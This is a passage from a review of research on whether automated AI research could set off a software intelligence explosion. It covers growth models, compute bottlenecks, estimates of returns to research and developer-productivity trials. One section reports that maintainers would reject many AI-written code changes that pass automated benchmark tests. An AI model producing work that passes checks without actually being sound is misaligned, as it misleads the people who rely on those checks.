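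These caps don't account for ideas getting harder to find. Once the pace is close to its cap, more AI researchers add almost nothing, but each gain in efficiency still makes the next one harder, so progress slows. If ρ is even slightly negative and compute stays fixed, the loop always fizzles out eventually. The dispute is about whether this happens after a doubling of efficiency or after a millionfold improvement.

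Amdahl's law is a special case of the same formula, with ρ at −1. The first row of the table is the case in which AI makes half the work instantaneous. If AI makes 80% of the work instantaneous, the whole runs at most five times as fast. Duraisamy (2025) applies the law to science in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, with an example in which AI does 40% of the work 90 times as fast and the total gets done about 65% faster. Making that AI another ten times faster would add only about one percentage point.

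Such a limit holds only while the share of work left to people stays the same. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, economist Benjamin Jones (2025) treats the share of tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of bottlenecks as three separate quantities. Amdahl's law assumes one particular strength for the bottlenecks. Those in AI research might be weaker than that, for instance if better-chosen experiments could partly make up for running fewer.

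### Davidson's case against a low cap

In the same Forethought note, Davidson gives several reasons to expect compute to constrain AI research less than capital constrains a factory. One is that economists' estimates of ρ come from situations where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an explosion would multiply labour many thousands of times. The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. The median answer was six times.

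Substitution also tends to be easier in long-run estimates than in short-run ones, perhaps because firms eventually invent production methods that suit the inputs they have. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks, while human firms need years. That seems too quick if finding the new methods takes experiments, because the reorganisation would then be limited by access to the same chips.

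Davidson argues that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. This doesn't help if only experiments near the size of the largest training runs are informative. He replies that if those experiments were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed over the past decade, and it didn't. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer experiments near that size. This is a good reply, although the number of researchers also rose over that period, which could have hidden part of the effect.

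Davidson puts nearly the most weight on the reply that the caps implied by economists' estimates are too low to believe. He finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold. From this he concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. Because he infers ρ from an intuition about the cap, his argument won't persuade anyone who doesn't share that intuition, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low cap.

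Davidson also thinks that within this range, the exact value of ρ makes little difference until AI labour is about 100,000 times human labour. The formula only partly supports this. With a thousandfold increase in labour, effort rises 32-fold if ρ is 0 but only 10-fold if ρ is −0.2. With a 100,000-fold increase, the figures are 316 and 20.

A comment under Davidson's post makes a historical argument that he had missed. Over the 13 years to 2025, the compute available for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold, while research labour grew perhaps 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. If neither could replace the other, either extra researchers would have achieved next to nothing in 2012, when compute was scarce, or extra compute would achieve next to nothing now. Neither seems true. The same assumption implies that companies should spend a smaller share of their budgets on chips as chips get cheaper.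 Spending on compute has instead risen relative to spending on researchers, whereas with ρ at −0.4 and compute growing 10,000 times as much as labour, it should have fallen to about a fortieth of its earlier level.

Davidson accepted this as a compelling objection to the simple version of the formula. He thought it was weaker if K stands for the number of near-frontier experiments, because that number hasn't grown by many orders of magnitude. The argument over compute therefore depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what works at large scale. In the original note, Davidson put the chance of a software explosion at 10–40%, despite the compute constraint. By a software explosion, he meant that effective compute would rise at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

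### What happens when researchers simulate the loop

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, runs the standard model many times with different values. The simulation begins when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. Compute then stays fixed, and nobody pauses the process to check whether it is safe. The elasticity of substitution is 1, so compute imposes no hard cap.

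The results depend mainly on three guesses. The first is how much software progress speeds up as soon as AI systems start doing the research. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, based partly on a survey of five AI researchers. The second is r, adjusted because extra labour helps less when compute is fixed. It ranges from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, which makes the chance of further acceleration about 60%. The third is how far software can improve before it reaches fundamental limits. They allow for a gain of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude and let r fall steadily to zero as software approaches those limits. They say this last range involves a fair amount of guesswork.

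In about 60% of the runs, at least three years of progress happen within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years do. A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall rate, including the contribution of growing compute. Three years is about the time it took to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT. Thirty years of progress in one year would require either a new paradigm or far larger efficiency gains than Davidson and Houlden consider likely.

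The 60% result also counts cases where the gains don't compound, because a large initial jump in speed can be enough to pass the three-year mark. The model assumes that software accounts for half of recent progress. If software progress became eight times as fast and then stayed at that speed, a year would bring eight years of software progress, which equals four years of overall progress, one more than the mark requires.

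### Other loops, and uneven software

Holding compute fixed helps isolate the software loop, but better AI can also help design chips, and it earns money that companies spend on more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Growth becomes explosive if these technological loops, together with the economic loop through rising output, outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In one simple simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the research in other sectors, and the model still reaches a singularity within six years. Tasks that still require humans don't prevent this as long as AI takes them over fast enough.

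"Singularity" here means that a quantity in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. A model with a singularity must stop describing reality before that date, but we can't infer from the singularity how far progress will get before the model fails.

The strengths of the loops add up, and in Cunningham and colleagues' model, self-sustaining acceleration requires a total above 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.8 could not sustain acceleration alone, but it could together with an economic loop of 0.3, although the economic loop would be much slower. Forethought put the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration alone at about 50% for software (the fastest loop), 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

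An explosion is harder, however, if software has several parts that must each improve. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary components, only one of which AI can improve. If each component uses half the compute and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the whole process becomes just under twice as efficient. Progress then stalls until AI learns to improve the other component. They call this a growth spurt. The limit is Amdahl's law again, applied to the software that researchers are improving instead of to their own tasks. Some components also have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses the chip at 50% of its capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

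They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter in the rest of the economy. The loop works as long as better algorithms improve the narrow capabilities, so software efficiency could grow explosively while AI improves much more slowly at messy work elsewhere.

### How fast can the loop turn?

In the standard model, doubling the number of researchers always multiplies the pace of progress by the same factor, whether there are a thousand researchers or a trillion. Trammell thinks this can't be right. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes by hiring enough engineers, because they have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, usually several times over. Training an AI model likewise involves computations that have to wait for earlier ones. So only a limited number of researchers can do useful work at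 once, and Trammell adds this limit to the model as a separate quantity. Better tools for dividing and coordinating the work can raise it.

What happens after full automation depends on how fast these tools improve. If they improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, there is an explosion, but it takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate only once. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people because new copies can start with everything the old ones know, but Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time gain, not remove the limit.

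Trammell's model weakens the usual argument from history. If software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown, both his model and the standard one predict no explosion with fixed inputs. If software has improved faster, the standard model predicts an explosion, but in Trammell's model one doesn't necessarily follow. Past research teams were small enough that a shortage of researchers usually mattered more than the difficulty of working in parallel, so past data contain little information about the limit on parallel work.

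Ord questions a different simplification, which is that the standard equation treats feedback as continuous, as if each tiny improvement immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, feedback comes in rounds, because somebody has to develop and train a better model before it can do any research. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Unless the rounds keep getting shorter, only finitely many fit into a year, so capabilities can't become infinite by a fixed date, however much each round improves AI.

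A 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how a self-reinforcing loop could produce unlimited growth in a finite time. Suppose AI researchers do the work needed to double computer speed, and the first doubling takes two years. The researchers run on those computers, so they then work twice as fast, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord proves that this kind of result requires the time per round to shrink towards zero fast enough that the sum of all the rounds stays finite. The amount of growth in each round hardly matters, provided that total growth has no upper limit.

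Real generation times almost certainly have a minimum. Suppose each round doubles capability on some scale, and the rounds take twelve months, six months, three months and six weeks, but can never take less than one month. After the fourth round, capability doubles every month. Growth no longer accelerates, so there is no singularity, but capability still increases about 4,000-fold a year. Ord finds a path like this plausible, with growth starting at human speed, accelerating as rounds get shorter, holding steady at machine speed, and finally reaching a plateau. The explosion and single speed-up positions would then each be partly right.

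Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period can't settle whether growth will keep accelerating unless we already know the form of the equation. Returns may be weak at one level of capability and strong at the next, or the reverse, so a measured r above 1 is only limited evidence for an explosion. The equations are also most sensitive near the threshold, where a small measurement error completely changes the long-run forecast.

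### From the condition to a number

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out how close AI is to the threshold. They break the software loop into three links. More capable AI adds to research effort, more effort makes software more efficient, and more efficient software raises capability. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of the three links, and the loop sustains itself if that product is above 1.

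They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score built from many benchmarks. Based on past models, gaining one ECI point seems to take about 15% more efficiency. They note that research effort and efficiency have both been roughly tripling each year, so they assume that 15% more effort eventually gives 15% more efficiency. Each ECI point therefore has to increase research effort by at least 15% to lead to the next one.

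There is almost no direct evidence on how much each point of capability adds to productivity. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic staff surveyed about another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so by this estimate the loop was not sustaining itself. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they expect recent gains in capability to have added more than earlier ones.

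The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that efficiency triples each year. One estimate they list is that AI software as a whole improves tenfold a year. If that figure is used and nothing else changes, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the same 9% is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

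Two members of the team, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They think an acceleration could fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

The pace of progress wouldn't show whether the loop is self-reinforcing either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for the loop, like the one used for diseases, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. The number can rise above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be fast for other reasons while the number is still below 1. The breakdown of research spending that Toner and colleagues ask for would help to measure the loop, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend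 on running AI researchers.

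## What the history of AI progress implies

Researchers estimate r, the returns to research effort, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. If software efficiency doubled twelve times while cumulative effort doubled eight times, r was 1.5. Nobody kept good records of either quantity, so every estimate uses proxies, and the choice of proxy can change whether r comes out above or below 1.

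### Counting papers, then counting chips and staff

Writing for Epoch AI in 2025, Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of published papers, which gives more weight to researchers who publish more. They measured software output using earlier estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given result had fallen. Those estimates give one average rate for each period, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume steady progress.

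Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models highest. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that a fully automated loop would speed up in all three areas. But the 90% intervals listed by Chan and colleagues are wide, running from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, and from 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 for the other two areas.

Paper counts miss much of the work inside AI companies, where many people train models and publish little. They also miss ideas from neighbouring fields. For example, the transformer uses residual connections (shortcuts that let information skip some layers), which were developed in large part through work in computer vision.

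Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's growth since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They weighted each input by its share of research spending, which was roughly two-thirds for compute. This assumes that a company in a competitive market buys each input until an extra dollar on either brings the same gain, so an input's share of spending reflects how much it matters. With these weights, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year while software efficiency grew about threefold, which makes r about 0.96.

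That figure describes a period when chips and staff were both growing. In a software explosion the chips stay fixed, so r multiplied by labour's share of research effort, here a third, has to exceed 1. The paper-based estimates then fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the OpenAI estimate to 0.3. Only the top of the language model interval still exceeds 1, at 1.07. The central estimates all stay below 1 even with Ho and Whitfill's lowest weight on compute, 59%, which comes from a 2024 budget with $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries.

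The rate of software progress matters more. Ho's best guess has since risen from threefold to tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). One way to estimate the rate is to compare the training compute of similarly capable models from different dates, but few models are suitable and the results can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute, which extrapolates to a 244-million-fold improvement over a full year.

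The table repeats the OpenAI calculation with different rates of software progress.

| Software efficiency gain per year | r | r after allowing for fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3-fold (Ho and Whitfill's input) | 0.96 | 0.3 |
| 10-fold (Ho's later best guess) | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 | 1.1 |

If compute doesn't matter, Ho's revised estimate of this one input is enough to change the result from a loop that narrowly fails to sustain itself to one that easily does. The loop fails under both the old and new estimates if compute has two-thirds of the weight.

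### How fast the pace could rise

Chan and colleagues estimate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in 17 months, assuming that the paper-based estimates still hold after full automation. They average those estimates across the three areas to get 1.40 for λ (the payoff from extra effort) and 1.01 for β (the growing difficulty of finding ideas). With compute left out, the pace is proportional to A^0.39, where A is software efficiency and 0.39 is the difference between the two exponents. Each doubling of efficiency raises the pace by 31%, so a tenfold rise takes about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues put the first doubling at 4.5 months, which is roughly the recent rate, and add up nine of them, each shorter than the last. By the end, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

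They attach several conditions. AI must already do all of the research, r must stay at its historical level, and shortages of compute or data must not slow progress. The effective number of AI researchers must also rise in proportion to software efficiency. They add that r must eventually fall below 1, because software can't improve beyond physical limits, but nobody knows how far off they are.

The condition about compute matters most. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, the exponent changes from 0.39 to −0.54. The first doubling of efficiency still takes 4.5 months, but each one after that takes 46% longer than the last, so efficiency doubles fewer than three times in 17 months, rather than nine times.

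The 17-month figure also depends on more than r. Ho and Whitfill consider a λ above 1 unrealistic, and they note that the data can't identify λ and β separately, although their ratio may be more reliable. Halving both exponents leaves r at about 1.4, but the tenfold rise then takes about 32 months. Even with a perfect estimate of r, we would know whether the loop speeds up but not how quickly.

### Must experiments grow with the frontier model?

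Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace compute. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, giving 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages during that time. The more companies shifted towards compute as its relative price fell, the higher the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour.

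When Whitfill and Wu measured compute in the ordinary way, as the total number of calculations available for research, they got an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour and compute can easily replace each other. If so, a fixed stock of chips wouldn't stop an explosion, which would only require r to exceed 1.

They then counted experiments instead of calculations, assuming that the compute needed for a useful experiment grows in proportion to the size of the company's largest training run. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

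The same data can support opposite conclusions about whether compute can replace labour, depending on which price is used. Suppose a family spends a growing share of its food budget on fish. If fish has become cheaper, the family is probably eating it in place of other food, but if fish has become more expensive, the family seems unable to do without it. AI companies have spent a growing share of their money on compute. The price of each calculation fell, which suggests that companies were replacing labour with compute. But near-frontier experiments became more expensive, because training runs grew faster than chip prices fell, which suggests that companies couldn't do without those experiments.

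What matters here is whether the size of a useful experiment stays a constant fraction of the main training run, however large or small that fraction is. If it does stay constant, better algorithms don't help, because they make the experiments and the main run more efficient by the same factor. But if automated researchers learned to draw reliable conclusions from ever smaller experiments, the same chips would support more and more experiments. We can't tell from company budgets whether automated researchers would learn to do this.

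Whitfill and Wu see advantages in both versions. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of the largest training run to the analysis shouldn't change the result, and it does. This is some evidence against the high elasticity, although the low one depends on the weakest number in the dataset, the ratio of research compute to training compute. Whitfill and Wu took this ratio from a single press report, which put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, and applied it to every company and year. As they admit, this in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed.

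Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments took 90% of the company's R&D compute and final training runs took 10%. The two sources may define research and training differently. An error in the ratio would matter little if it were the same factor every year, but if the true ratio changed a lot, both elasticities could be wrong.

### Gains that came from scale

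Estimates of r attribute improvements in software to research effort. But compute was growing quickly at the same time, and some software improvements help more in larger training runs. Some of the progress attributed to research could therefore have come from the growth in compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had made language model training more efficient. They started from an earlier estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without well-known improvements, such as newer ways of normalising the signals inside a network or telling a model where each word stands in a text. Most of these saved less than half the compute. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to the transformer, would give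 a factor of 21.7, but a small model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as a 2012-style model. Even with published estimates for better data and other changes the team didn't test, the total gain at small scale was about 76-fold.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from improvements that help more at larger scale. Before the transformer, language models commonly used a design called long short-term memory (LSTM). Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, they estimate that switching to an early transformer gave a 352-fold gain. Correcting the balance between model size and amount of training data, known as the move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, gave another 3.7-fold gain.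 All the improvements that work equally well at any scale gave a combined gain of 2.6-fold.

These factors multiply to about 3,360, or 11.7 doublings of efficiency. The two changes that depend on scale account for 10.4 of those doublings, or 88%. The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues think it could come from better data, inventions they left out, or errors in the extrapolation.

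They give the example of a hypothetical company that trains the same kind of modern transformer every year, using more compute each time but inventing nothing. Its efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. Anyone who estimated r from the LSTM comparison would credit the company's researchers with years of progress when they had only scaled up an old invention.

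In a software explosion, training compute stays fixed, so this source of gains would run out and r would be lower than the historical estimates. New inventions might also be harder to spot if, like the transformer, they show large benefits only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues say some might even do worse than existing algorithms in small tests. They conclude that limits on compute "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress".

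This is good evidence that scale matters, but much weaker evidence for the exact share. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 calculations, while the 2023 figures are for training runs of about 10^22, so the extrapolation covers a factor of roughly 100,000. Even if the measured difference in scaling is off by 25%, the two large changes account for most of the explained gains. But the study stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since. Epoch AI also notes that in the year before its essay appeared, models improved without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale.

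### Better data counted as better algorithms

Better data is a likelier explanation for that improvement. The usual measure of software progress doesn't distinguish between a cleverer algorithm and cleaner text.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effects of better data and better model recipes on pretraining, the early stage of training in which a model learns from a huge body of text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text, then trained small models using combinations of the two. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 text came from the whole web, with a trained classifier used to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model. Over the period, better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score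 on a set of mostly multiple-choice tests 12-fold, and better model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. Much of that work made very large training runs possible, for instance by keeping them from failing partway, and a small experiment can't measure that benefit. Clean data may also matter less to large models, which have room to learn from messy text as well.

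Much of the work behind better data doesn't appear in paper counts or a company's headcount, which is a problem for estimates of r. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, and Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion. If this spending grew faster than the effort that researchers counted, their estimates of r are too high.

Ho and Whitfill accept that an explosion could happen even if most software progress came from better data. Dependence on data could make one less likely, because curation draws on a limited stock of human text and nobody can keep filtering the same web pages forever. But filtering suits automated researchers, because they can train small models on different selections and see which does best. AI can also write new training problems and check the answers.

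### From past researchers to automated ones

Headcount is a rough measure of research effort even where the figures are accurate. Whitfill and Wu's staff numbers include people in operations and product teams, which distorts the measure unless researchers stayed a constant share of the total. Headcount also doesn't capture differences in ability or, increasingly, the work AI agents do. Anyone who estimated r the same way from 2026 data would miss much of the growth in research labour and attribute the agents' results to people.

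Errors in measuring effort can bias estimates of r in either direction. Ho and Whitfill think their OpenAI estimate may be too low because it leaves out academic research, which companies use and which has probably grown more slowly than they have. Including it would lower the measured growth in effort and raise the estimate of r. But they acknowledge that academic ideas may be less useful to companies if nobody has tested them at frontier scale.

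Even with better records, we couldn't predict how a million AI researchers would perform. The growth model was designed for economies in which research effort and productivity rise by a few per cent a year, not for a workforce that grows by orders of magnitude. It also treats an increase in researchers' ability as an increase in their number. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. If ability matters more than numbers, past data could understate what better AI would contribute. But Ho and Whitfill also say that intelligence has plausibly risen much more slowly than effective compute, so r could be lower if it measured gains in intelligence instead.

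*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) addresses part of this problem by separating improvements in capability from improvements in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of compute. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does more work, but research is still limited by how fast people do the remaining tasks. Improving only capability spreads the same compute over more and more tasks.

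Tadepalli estimates capability growth from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, and takes efficiency growth from the existing literature. Each kind of improvement has its own r, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1. The central estimate of r is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. That figure is probably too high if experiments are a serious constraint, because the model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute for experiments and training.

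Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, and uncertainty about how fast it has been improving affects the result more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion never happens in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happens 85% of the time in the fifth with the fastest.

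## Trials of how much AI speeds up human developers

Growth models and historical estimates both need a figure for research effort, and AI agents now contribute part of that effort. A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure how much they add. Researchers randomly choose who may use AI, or for which tasks. With enough people and tasks, any difference in completion time should then be due to the AI, rather than to keen users being faster anyway or saving AI for easy tasks. Most of these trials have studied software developers, whose work is much closer to a research engineer's than to a research scientist's.

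### The slowdown of early 2025

METR published the best-known trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), in July 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were large and old, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. On 136 tasks developers could use any AI tools, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other 110 they could not use generative AI.

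Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Neither the developers nor the 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts who forecast the result had expected a slowdown. The developers still believed afterwards that AI had made them faster.

| Estimate | Time per task with AI | Equivalent speed (without AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 1.64 |
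| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 1.32 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 1.25 |
| Measured | 19% more | 0.84 |

The developers estimated task times reasonably well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times, so they mainly misjudged the effect of AI. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might make the time seem shorter, but Becker and colleagues found only unclear evidence that developers were accepting slower work because it was easier.

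Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, and the developers said the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over years. Becker and colleagues therefore warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help a lot.

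The result also depends on how productivity is measured. For tasks of the same expected length, developers wrote 47% more code when they could use AI. Even with the slowdown, they wrote more code per hour, so counting lines would have shown a productivity gain in the same trial. Several earlier field studies counted lines of code or submitted changes and found gains of 14–51%.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

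METR started a second trial in August 2025, as coding agents were becoming common. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for those ten (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new recruits (interval from 15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include no effect.

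METR thinks these figures probably understate the speed-up, because the trial lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers than before said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

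Developers can change a trial's result a lot by holding back a few tasks. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 18, which more than doubles the developer's speed. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the measured saving is only 10%.

Even the first trial had this problem to some extent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant says they left out tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and large open-ended tasks that were hard to define. They also expected the trial's result to be out of date within three months.

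Other problems make the second trial hard to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers who would have worked without AI at the higher rate. Some people ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to "no AI". *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, looked for larger effects within the data, though no reanalysis can recover tasks that developers didn't submit. It found a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer whom AI helped most.

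METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, although this kind of trial has become unreliable. That seems likely, but it depends more on interviews with developers than on the measured times. Developers who refuse to work without AI evidently value it, but their refusal doesn't show that it speeds them up, because the first trial showed that people can value a tool that slows them down.

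### How far to trust a felt speed-up

Trials that require people to work without AI are getting harder to run, so researchers increasingly rely on surveys. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast as they would without AI. The same people thought AI had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR had expected the figure for speed to be higher than the one for value, which makes sense because people can use AI to do unimportant work faster.

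Respondents estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Developers in the first trial had forecast a similar gain in speed at around the same time, but the measured effect was a slowdown. They believed they were working about 1.5 times as fast as they really were. If people in 2026 overestimated by the same factor, those who felt three times as fast were really twice as fast, which is still a large gain. But nobody knows whether the error has grown or shrunk. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the earlier overestimates.

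METR (2026) also estimated time savings from records of people's work with AI. Seven of its technical staff supplied 5,305 transcripts from the coding agent Claude Code. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time people had spent. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. METR treats this as an upper bound because the transcripts cover only work that people chose to give to the agent, and they might never have done some of it by hand.

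*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants, also found that perceived gains are more positive than objectively measured ones. It found no consistent answer to whether the assistants improve productivity in general.

### Code that passes the tests

The first trial was surprising partly because AI was already doing well on coding benchmarks. Without human help, the best models of early 2025 could complete 40–52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A task counts as solved if the AI's code passes automated tests. On a real project, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, also has to agree to merge it (add it to the project).

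Whitfill, Wu and two colleagues compared the two standards in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. Nobody told the maintainers which changes came from AI.

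The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, even though these had been accepted before, so Whitfill and colleagues scaled up the AI results to compensate. A model whose changes the maintainers accepted on 34% of the problems, for example, would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have turned down about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by the tests.

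Some of the rejected code was only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the problem. Whitfill and colleagues say this could make the 2025 slowdown slightly less surprising, because a developer who gets a nearly finished solution from AI still has to find out what is wrong with it. The changes in this study were small, with the human versions averaging about 17 lines.

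The gap doesn't show that AI can't write acceptable code, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise the code after a review. Newer models may also do better, since the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality. Automated tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the benchmark, choosing problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests with this flaw. Those problems make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark. METR's maintainers found such a mistake in only one of the 27 problems they checked, but if it is more common than that, the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

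The study fits Narayanan's division of software engineering, in which AI speeds up execution but people still have to deliver a result they can vouch for. It is weaker evidence that this division will last. The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments seemed to widen with newer models, but that trend mostly disappeared when Whitfill and colleagues looked only at models that were the best of their time.

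### Trials closer to AI research

In 2026 researchers ran two small experiments on tasks that AI researchers do. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor et al., 2026) studied people trying to reproduce published results by running the original code, which often requires installing outdated software and fixing errors before the code runs. Five people with master's degrees in data science tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science. They made 50 randomly assigned attempts, 25 with an agent running GPT-5.4 and 25 without generative AI.

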